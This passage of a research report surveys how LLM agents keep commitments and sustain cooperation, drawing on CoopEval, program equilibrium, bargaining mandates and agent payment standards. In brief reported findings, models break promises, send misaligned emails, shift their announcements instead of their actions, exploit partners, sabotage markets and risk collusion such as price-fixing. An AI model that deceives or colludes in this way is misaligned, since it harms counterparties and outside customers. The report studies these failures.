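| GPT, Diner's Dilemma | Almost never | Yes | 2.00, against 3.00 if all ordered the cheap dish |

All four cases would score nearly perfectly if only switching were measured. Counting only commitment breaks would put the two Diner's Dilemma groups together, although one cooperated and the other didn't. Neither measure shows who gained or lost when an agent didn't do what it had announced.

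### Tests of other promises

Both studies of broken commitments used models older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which Shapira and colleagues tested for sycophancy. Newer models may therefore behave differently. Other work from 2026 examines promises in less artificial settings.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) followed models that ran competing businesses in a simulation and emailed each other. The researchers could check 525 promises to send money or products. The models kept 31.5% of the 467 promises in ordinary emails and 56.9% of the 58 in emails that the researchers classed as misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 29% of its promises in ordinary emails and 83% of those in misaligned ones. The sample of promises in misaligned emails is small, but the result counts against the idea that models break promises mainly when they are scheming.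 They may just fail to act on many ordinary promises.

An agent may also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether an agent that promises to act later will still be running when the time comes. A chatbot that says it will check back tomorrow, for example, may have no way to start a conversation. The paper calls a commitment empty when the reply relies on an ability the agent lacks. An agent can break such a promise without changing its mind or intending to deceive.

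It is also a mistake for an agent to keep a promise after the other party has released it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, accepted a direct release from anyone and dropped the promise. Nearly all the models also resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. A rule about who may release a promise corrected the tendency to accept a release from anyone. To avoid resuming promises when bystanders tell it to, an agent could check its own record of which promises are still in force.

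*Self-CTRL* (2026) comes close to training models to keep their word. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to make what a model says about its behaviour better match what it does. One version trains the model to state rules that better predict its responses, and the other trains it to follow the rules it has stated. The difference would matter for promises, because a partner who has already relied on an announcement needs the model to act as it announced. GPT and Claude became honest in the Diner's Dilemma by changing their announcements instead, and they kept ordering the expensive dish.

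## Four ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents

A company can train only its own agents to keep their word. Whoever runs the marketplace where agents meet can instead change the rules so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating. In the CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues compare four such changes, called cooperation mechanisms. Agents can play many rounds with the same partner, or meet new partners who can see their records. They can also hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign a contract for payments that depend on what each of them does.

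### When repeated play pays

In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

Now suppose there is a probability δ of another round after each one, and each player cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is one half or more. The experiments set δ at 0.8, so the expected total is 10 points for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

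The players must not know which round will be the last. If they did, both would defect in that round no matter what had happened before. Neither would then lose anything by defecting in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The calculation works for other social dilemmas too. Let R be a player's payoff when all cooperate, P the payoff when all defect, and T the payoff from defecting while the others cooperate. Cooperation can hold if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

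Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust game, the benchmark includes a Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns it minus $2. The Public Goods game again has a shared pool that grows by half, but each of the three players has only 1 point to keep or contribute.

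| Game | All cooperate (R) | All defect (P) | Cheating (T) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Public Goods | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Trust (trustee) | 10 | 4 | 20 | 0.625 |

The models could see only the last three rounds, but that is enough to sustain the threat because each round of punishment adds new defections to the record. Even a partner who forgave after three rounds would deter cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The cheater would gain 1 point immediately and then lose about 1.95 points on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512).

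### Records, mediators and contracts

Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round, so a cheater may never meet the victim again. Later partners can still punish the cheater if they see what happened. In one version, players see only their current partner's recent games. In the other, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had played, and how those players' partners had played before that.

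The fuller records matter in theory because punishing a cheater otherwise looks the same as cheating. Suppose Ann defects against Bob because Bob cheated somebody else. Ann's record now contains a defection, and a new partner who doesn't know about Bob may punish her for it. If Ann expects this, she may not punish Bob. A partner who can also see Bob's record will understand why she defected.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If one player acts alone, delegating gets the other the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice. If the mediator cooperated even for a lone delegator,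 the other player could defect and take all 3 points.

A contract leaves the players free to choose but changes what they earn, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player t points. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − t. If the other player defects, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out. When t is above 1, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

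### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Suppose a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. With a mediator or a contract, the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats. Repeated play and the fuller reputation records also allow this if another round is likely enough. For the shorter records, they prove only that an ordinary equilibrium can give these payoffs, and it may rely on empty threats. The same weaker result applies to repeated play and reputation when players remember only a limited number of rounds, as in the experiments.

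Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, because a player who cooperates alone loses a point and signing a contract alone has no effect. The theorem shows that cooperation can last once the players expect it of each other, but it doesn't show that they will come to expect it.

### Six models in four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the smaller Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times under each mechanism, except that under reputation the partners changed at random. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions. Before playing with a mediator or a contract, each player proposed one, and the players voted on which proposal to use.

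The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Public Goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, shorter records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
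| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it contributed about 20% of the time in Public Goods.

The thresholds for δ don't predict where repeated play works well. Trust has the highest threshold, yet repeated play scored best there and beat mediators and contracts. It did poorly in the Traveler's Dilemma and Public Goods, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. Public Goods is also harder because a player who stops contributing to punish one cheater hurts the third player as well.

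Contracts did best overall mostly because of their results in Public Goods. In that game, 94% of the models' proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Because the players voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Mediators did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". It scored 0.24 with mediators, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning.

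A high average can hide very unequal payoffs, because a contract moves points between players. In Public Goods with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone contributes and nobody transfers points. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely.

The scores also leave out effects on anyone outside the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, cooperating means two sellers keep their prices high, which their customers might consider price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same mechanisms to collude in ways that harm other people.

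Three runs are too few to compare particular match-ups, so averages over many match-ups are better evidence. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or find new ways to exploit their partners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde adds that the team tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a different design for reputation or contracts might change the ranking.

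### When better-scoring models spread

If users switch to the models that earn the most, the mix of agents in a market will change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the shares of those that scored best against the current mix. The average score rose to 0.99 with repeated play and to almost exactly 1 with mediators and contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, disappeared from the mix. They didn't run the simulation for reputation, where a model's score can't be tied to a fixed set of partners.

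A simpler population helps explain the rise. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ at 0.8, suppose a share x of the players cooperate until their partner defects, and the rest always defect. Two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn 5 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 4. On average, cooperators earn 4 + 6x and defectors earn 5 + 2x, so cooperators spread if they start as more than a quarter of the population. If the game lasts only one round, cooperators earn 2x and defectors 1 + 2x, so cooperators always die out.

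If cooperators start as less than a quarter of the population, they die out even with repeated play. The scores near 1 therefore depend partly on which models were in the population at the start. The simulation also changed only the shares of six existing models, while real developers could build new ones that exploit cooperators.

### Why reputation did so badly

The models had trouble using each other's records. Under the reputation mechanism, uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies came up in 58% of their decisions, far more often than under any other. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record at all, so building a good record brought little reward.

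Bad records also accumulated early. In the first round of Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis defected or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time. This gave their next partners a reason to defect too, and those defections were added to the records.

The fuller records, which should work better in theory, led to lower scores than the shorter ones. With the shorter records, the score in the Prisoner's Dilemma also fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde suggests that a contract states how the incentives have changed, while a player has to work out for itself what a record implies. The models also had no way to agree on a norm for judging each other.

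Reputation worked better in an experiment where agents passed on judgments as well as facts. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which players meet a new partner every round and alternate between the roles of giver and receiver. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b. A player who helps now and is helped in the next round at least breaks even if γb ≥ c, where γ is the weight the player gives to the next round's payoff. If c is 1 and b is 4, γ must be at least one quarter. As before, universal defection is also an equilibrium.

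Only the receiver sees what the giver did, and it then sends the whole group a message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Across eight models, this gossip consistently increased cooperation, and the groups gradually shut out persistent defectors. A simple good-or-bad signal couldn't fully replace the messages. These results seem to conflict with CoopEval, where richer records reduced cooperation, but those records only gave agents a longer list of past games to interpret, without the judgment that a critical message includes.

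Reputation does affect how language models behave in some other settings. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which draws on 3.3 million model calls, reports that group labels and norms determined how agents treated strangers, while reputation determined how they treated individuals they knew. Agents were not hostile to newcomers, who had no record. This fits the CoopEval results, in which players without a history were treated relatively well.

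### Longer memories

CoopEval's models saw at most four past rounds, and within that range memory length made little difference to repeated play. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven open models play each other for up to 500 rounds and showed them from 0 to 80 past rounds. Longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time at every memory length.

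Liu and colleagues think that a stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the prompt for many rounds and prevents trust from recovering. When they kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real history with a cooperative one, cooperation largely returned. They also trained the small model Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history in the prompt, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

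Unforgiving strategies are especially vulnerable to mistakes. If two players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, and either one's defection ends cooperation for good, they have only a 13% chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. Forgiving an occasional defection helps cooperation survive such accidents, although forgiving too easily invites cheating.

Repetition can even reduce cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) had models play cooperative or selfish characters, and found that GPT-4o pairs with at least one selfish player generally cooperated less in repeated games than in single rounds. CoopEval's score of 0.59 may therefore not carry over to longer games or to agents with other instructions.

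### Contracts and mediators in less tidy settings

In CoopEval, contracts were free to draw up, and the software always collected the payments. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a messier setting, in which eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. A trader could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds, and from round 51 the researchers added programs that always cheated.

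Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with a mediator and 1,209 when they could only talk to each other. They earned slightly less than that with contracts (1,130) or public reputation scores (1,105). Each contract covered a single deal and set a 6-point penalty for not delivering. The agents rejected many proposals or let them expire, and they broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts.

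This is weaker evidence against contracts than it seems. Even without a formal mechanism, the traders dealt repeatedly with the same neighbours and could see how each had behaved. Contracts were therefore compared with repeated play, whereas CoopEval compared them with a single round. Ng and Shen also ran each version of the market only once. In one of their later runs with a mediator, agents instructed to sabotage the market appeared to raise honest agents' earnings by 14%, which is more than the difference between contracts and talk alone. The mediator's 29% lead is larger than both differences, so it is harder to dismiss.

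In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared unenforced promises with contracts. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to give up chips for each other's later moves, but on average the six models failed to keep these promises 32% of the time, sometimes because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 1% of the time and Qwen3-30B failed 94% of the time.

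How the players recorded their agreement strongly affected whether both reached the goal. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both succeeded in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with a contract in computer code that transferred the chips automatically. With an agreement in ordinary language, another model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it, and both players succeeded in 46% of games. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and players usually still had to trade for the rest. With ordinary-language agreements, they proposed fewer of these trades, often explaining that they already had a contract.

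Whether a mechanism is worth using can also depend on its cost. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons, including CoopEval, for largely ignoring such costs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, so it is worth using only if it costs each player less than 1 point.

### Steady habits or outside enforcement

Repeated play and reputation depend on agents behaving fairly consistently. An agent cooperates today because it expects its partner to reward this later, but nothing forces the partner to do so. Both mechanisms work less well if owners often replace the models behind their agents, or if agents choose partly at random.

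Mediators and contracts can work between agents that have no reputation and will never meet again. The agents still have to decide to delegate or sign, which can go wrong, as it did with GPT-4o. After that, they rely on the mediator to follow its plan or on somebody to collect the payments. Contracts can work even when collection is uncertain. If a defector has to pay t points but the payment goes through only with probability e, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is better as long as e × t is above 1. A payment of 2 therefore works if collection succeeds more than half the time, and a payment of 4 works if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, provided the defector can pay that much.

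Another approach is to give agents a score for how similar they are, since an agent that expects its partner to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that the effect of these scores varied drastically between models. Tewolde reports that cooperation generally rose with the score, but that it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was random. Anyone who could fake the score could therefore exploit agents that rely on it.

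The mechanisms also differ in whether an agent can act on a good reason to change its mind. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma learns that it will lose an extra L points if it cooperates in this round. If it has already delegated to a mediator, it can't defect and loses the L points. Under a contract with a payment of 2, it will defect if L is above 1, and its partner loses nothing, because the payment replaces the 2 points the partner would have earned from cooperation.

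In repeated play with δ at 0.8 and an unforgiving partner, the player will defect only if L is above 3. The partner then expects 4 points in total instead of 10 and receives no compensation. Both players would do better if the partner could check the reason and overlook the defection, but a record of actions alone doesn't show the reason.

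## Bargaining through an agent with fixed instructions

Mediators and contracts require both sides to cooperate. A person or firm can also commit alone, by sending an agent to bargain within limits that the agent cannot exceed. The person or firm is called the principal, and the agent's instructions and limits are called its mandate. Schelling's 1956 essay describes two ways this can strengthen the principal's bargaining position. The principal can give the agent instructions that are very hard to change and let the other side see them. It can also choose an agent with incentives of its own. For example, a driver who threatens to sue over a single accident may be bluffing, but the driver's insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

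### Two mandates that rule out a trade

A buyer values a machine at 100, and supplying it costs the seller 60. Any price between these amounts leaves both better off, and a price of 80 splits the gain of 40 evenly. If the buyer sends an agent that the seller knows cannot pay more than 70, the seller has to choose between gaining 10 and gaining nothing. It sells for 70, and the buyer's gain rises from 20 to 30.

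The seller can do the same by sending an agent that cannot accept less than 90. If both sides do this, no price satisfies both mandates, so there is no trade. In the table, the buyer's gain comes first.

| | Seller's agent is free | Seller's agent needs at least 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is free | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Buyer's agent can pay at most 70 | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

This is a milder form of Chicken. Let r be the probability that the seller has limited its agent. The buyer expects 30(1 − r) from limiting its own agent and 20 − 10r from leaving it free, so limiting it is better only if r is below one half. If each side limits its agent half the time, a quarter of the trades fail and each side gains 15 on average instead of 20. Either side can avoid this by showing its mandate before the other has written one, so both have a reason to hurry, as in a commitment race.

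A fixed limit also prevents the agent from using what it learns. Suppose the machine costs the seller either 60 or 75, and the two agents learn which only once they start talking. If the cost is 75, an agent with a limit of 70 buys nothing, while an agent without a limit splits the smaller gain and pays 87.50. When the two costs are equally likely, the buyer gains 15 on average with the limit and 16.25 without it. The buyer does better on average with the limit only if the probability of the higher cost is below about 44%.

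A contingent mandate does better than either. An agent that can pay at most 10 more than the seller's cost will pay 70 or 85, and the buyer gains 22.50 on average. However, the agent must be able to check the cost, which the seller has an incentive to exaggerate.

### Mandates that the buyer can change

The limit works only if the buyer can't change it during the negotiation. If the seller refuses 70, the buyer would rather pay 80 and gain 20 than go without the machine. A buyer who can send the agent a new limit will therefore do so. A seller who foresees this will ignore the announced limit and refuse 70, and the price returns to 80.

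Often the seller can't tell whether the buyer can raise its limit. Let w be the probability that it can. A seller who holds out for 80 gains 20 if the buyer can raise the limit and nothing if it can't, for an average gain of 20w. Accepting 70 gains 10, so the seller should hold out if w is above one half. Buyers who can't raise their limits then get no machine, because sellers have learned that many other buyers can quietly raise theirs. These buyers would have done better with no commitment, as would a central bank that turns strict without convincing the public.

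To convince the seller, the buyer has to show that nobody acting for it will make a better offer later. Making the agent impossible to contact isn't enough, because the buyer could send a second agent with a limit of 80 after the first one fails.

### Programs that read each other's code

When the agents are programs, each side may be able to read the other's instructions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to make cooperation possible in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a version in which the program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

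With CoopEval's payoffs, a player gets 2 points for submitting the same program as its opponent and at most 1 for submitting anything else, because the opponent's program then defects. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. It requires no mediator or later rounds.

It is also very fragile. Two developers who both want to cooperate would have to agree on the exact text of their programs in advance, because programs that differ only in a variable name will defect against each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2012 critique by the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, who objected that such programs cooperate only with the exact programs that the equilibrium specifies.

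Later designs respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. If two programs each run the other and copy its choice, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 design avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise running the other program and copying its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and all the others copy it. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average. Against this design, a program that always defects gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.1, so it does worse than one that cooperates.

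Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate with another program if they can prove that it will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs, as long as each can analyse the other.

All these designs suit short programs better than language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A seller might see the instruction "never pay more than 70" in a model's prompt, but that doesn't prove the model will follow it. A limit in the payment software is easier to trust, because the software will block a payment of 80 even if the model agrees to it.

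### Disclosing a secret only to a committed partner

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend program equilibrium to cases where the players have private information. In their example, two countries, here called North and South, are close to war over a territory. North proposes how to divide it, and they fight if South refuses. North doesn't know whether South's army is strong or weak.

A made-up example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose a strong South would win 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and fighting costs each country a tenth of the territory's value. A strong South then refuses anything below 60% of the territory, while a weak one accepts 20%. If North thinks there is a 20% chance that South is strong, it can offer 20% and expect the equivalent of 68% of the territory on average. Offering 60% would avoid war but leave North with only 40%. North therefore makes the low offer, and if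 South is strong, there is a war.

In this example, war with a strong South is worth 20% of the territory to North and 60% to South, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave North 30% and South 70%. South could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. North wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, but it would attack once it knew the location, so South keeps the inspectors out. This differs from what theorists often expect, which is that a strong side will prove its strength whenever it can because silence would look like an admission of weakness.

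DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. South uses a commitment device, such as a program, that admits the inspectors only if North's device is already bound to offer the peaceful division and leave the weak point alone. If North submits any other device, South discloses nothing and punishes North. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it, including outcomes that waste no possible gain. Earlier results excluded many of these outcomes because players could profit by lying about their private information. In this setup, players can't lie about what they disclose because it is verified.

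A rule such as "I will disclose if you will" can be circular. The theorem avoids this by having each device recognise the specific devices it will cooperate with, which brings back the fragility of the exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a version based on Oesterheld's programs, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. They say that current systems lack these abilities and present their result as an upper bound on cooperation. In the machine example, the seller could show its accounts to a buyer's agent that is bound to split the gain evenly, and withhold them from one that would use them to push the price down to 60.

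### Other ways for AI systems to commit

AI systems might make their commitments believable in several other ways. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the options for advanced systems that deal with each other and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Others inspect the agent's code or reasoning | Current systems are opaque, and an agent could set something in motion before it lets others look |
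| Arbitrator | A far more capable system, which the agents build together, checks their intentions | It may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | Two agents that can't read each other rely on a third that both trust | It depends on similarities and shared history that are hard to create |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds without any further decision | It can't express complex agreements or cope with surprises |
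| Delegate with different aims | The principal appoints an agent that wants to carry out the commitment | Others must believe that the delegate has those aims |
| Repeated dealings and reputation | Breaking a commitment costs the agent future business | An agent may behave well only until the stakes are high enough |

It is hard to know how capable an arbitrator would need to be. Leskelä points out that researchers still largely fail to understand a worm with 302 neurons, even though their own brains are far larger. Automatic devices are easier to understand, but they can go wrong when the world doesn't match their designers' assumptions. Leskelä cites nuclear deterrence, where details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches.

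A delegate whose aims differ from its principal's can be useful in business. For example, a manager whose only job is to keep a company in its market will resist a new competitor even when the owner would find it more profitable to accommodate it. But the other side may find an AI delegate's intentions no easier to check than its principal's. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation and letting the other side watch the training. However, carrying out the agreement would probably require a more general system, whose intentions would again be hard to check.

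The buyer's agent with a limit of 70 is partly an automatic device. Because its limit is fixed, the limit is easy to check, but the agent can't adapt to a seller whose costs have risen.

Leskelä also suggests that cooperative promises may be easier to make credible than threats. Checking an agent's intentions takes effort on both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help with the checking. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they can carry out a destructive threat without being able to represent a complicated trade.

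### Proving the rule and proving the facts

Buyers and sellers can also fail to trade even when their mandates sound compatible. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that have different information about how much a product is worth to the buyer. The model assumes the principals can't easily override their mandates once the agents have received this information.

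The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value. If it estimates the value at mₛ, it charges (1 − η)mₛ. The buyer's agent estimates the value at m_b and insists on keeping a share σ, so it pays at most (1 − σ)m_b. They trade only if the price is no higher than this limit.

Suppose both shares are 20%, the seller's agent estimates the value at 110 and the buyer's agent estimates it at 100. The seller's agent asks for 88 but the buyer's agent can pay only 80, so they don't trade, even though both are following the same rule. To lower its price to 80, the seller's agent would have to leave the buyer about 27% of its own estimate.

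If the buyer's agent suspects that the seller ignored its promised rule, the seller can provide execution evidence, which shows that its software applied the rule to the inputs it declared. But the buyer's agent still estimates the value at 100, so a price of 88 is still above its limit. The seller could instead provide signal evidence, which shows what its data indicated about the value. If this persuades the buyer's agent to raise its estimate to 110, its limit rises to 88 and they can trade. However, signal evidence doesn't show whether the seller followed its rule, and neither kind of evidence proves what the product is worth.

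Xie argues that proof that a rule was followed can give agents more freedom, even though it excludes some actions. A buyer who can't check the seller's rule may give its agent a mandate so strict that the agent rejects some good offers. In a numerical example, when the seller can provide evidence that it followed its rule, it chooses a restrained pricing rule and the buyer chooses a more lenient mandate. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, before subtracting the cost of the evidence.

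The example shows that this can happen, but not that it usually will. Xie sets the cost to the buyer of using a strict mandate at 0.223. According to the paper's figures, the buyer changes its mandate only if this cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228.

Sellers may also provide too little or too much evidence. Proof that a seller followed a restrained rule saves buyers the work of checking, but the seller doesn't receive that benefit, so the seller may not provide enough. If the evidence mainly justifies a higher price, the seller may provide more than is good for buyers and sellers together.

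### Standards for signed mandates

Payment companies are developing ways to prove what a principal has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's instructions in cryptographically signed mandates, so others can check who approved them and whether anyone has altered them. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, describes a new version that lets an agent make pre-authorised purchases when no human is present, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Mastercard has developed a compatible system called Verifiable Intent.

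These systems are in use or on offer, but the industry hasn't settled on a common standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops standards for signing in without passwords, announced in April that it would draw on both designs. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes specifications that its working groups are still developing. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has released for comment a draft framework that would let companies involved in a payment look up what the consumer had authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

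Merchants will probably have to support several protocols, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make theirs work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were also cooperating on protocols for agents.

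A signed mandate protects against unauthorised purchases, but doesn't by itself commit the buyer to a price. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, writes that secure agent payments require, among other things, a verifiable identity for the agent, clear limits, and a person who can withdraw its authority at any time. That last safeguard is sensible for consumers, but it weakens a bargaining commitment. A signed limit of 70 proves that the agent may spend up to 70, but the buyer could still sign a new mandate for 80 a minute later. To convince the seller, the buyer would also have to give up the power to issue a new mandate for that purchase, at least for a while.

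Showing a mandate can hurt the buyer. If the mandate authorises the agent to pay up to the 100 that the machine is worth, a seller who reads it can ask for 100. Xie notes that a protocol could compare an offer with the buyer's limit without revealing the limit. But a buyer who wants to use a limit of 70 as a commitment has to reveal it.

It is also hard to judge from the result alone whether an agent followed its mandate. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes a simulated market where agents trade under private mandates and the software checks each action. Of 861 runs that didn't earn full credit, 99 reached a state that a fully successful run of the same task had also produced, so a check of the outcome alone could have missed what went wrong. The paper calls the simulation "verifiable" because it keeps enough information for others to reconstruct and rescore each run. It doesn't claim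 that the simulation would be secure in a real market.

### Agents that traded real belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade real goods on behalf of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then used the answers to write their agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. The employees later exchanged the goods in person.

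The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants generally rated the deals as fair. But because the interviews were short and nobody could intervene, the agents sometimes lacked important information. For example, one bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one they already owned.

Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned some participants the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on average. These are large differences for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 was balanced, their average rating was 4.05 for deals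 by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku.

Some people told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. This fits Schelling's account, since the other agents couldn't see these instructions and an order to haggle hard doesn't stop an agent from giving way. Anthropic didn't test whether visible, binding limits would have worked better. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and strangers or competing firms might behave differently.

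A larger simulation suggests that poor searching can hurt a principal more than weak bargaining. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when agents had to search for themselves, seeing 100 results instead of three lowered customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

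All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A price limit does not correct this bias, because an early offer can be within the limit and still be poor. The models in both trials date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may search and bargain better.

### Who is bound by an agent's statement

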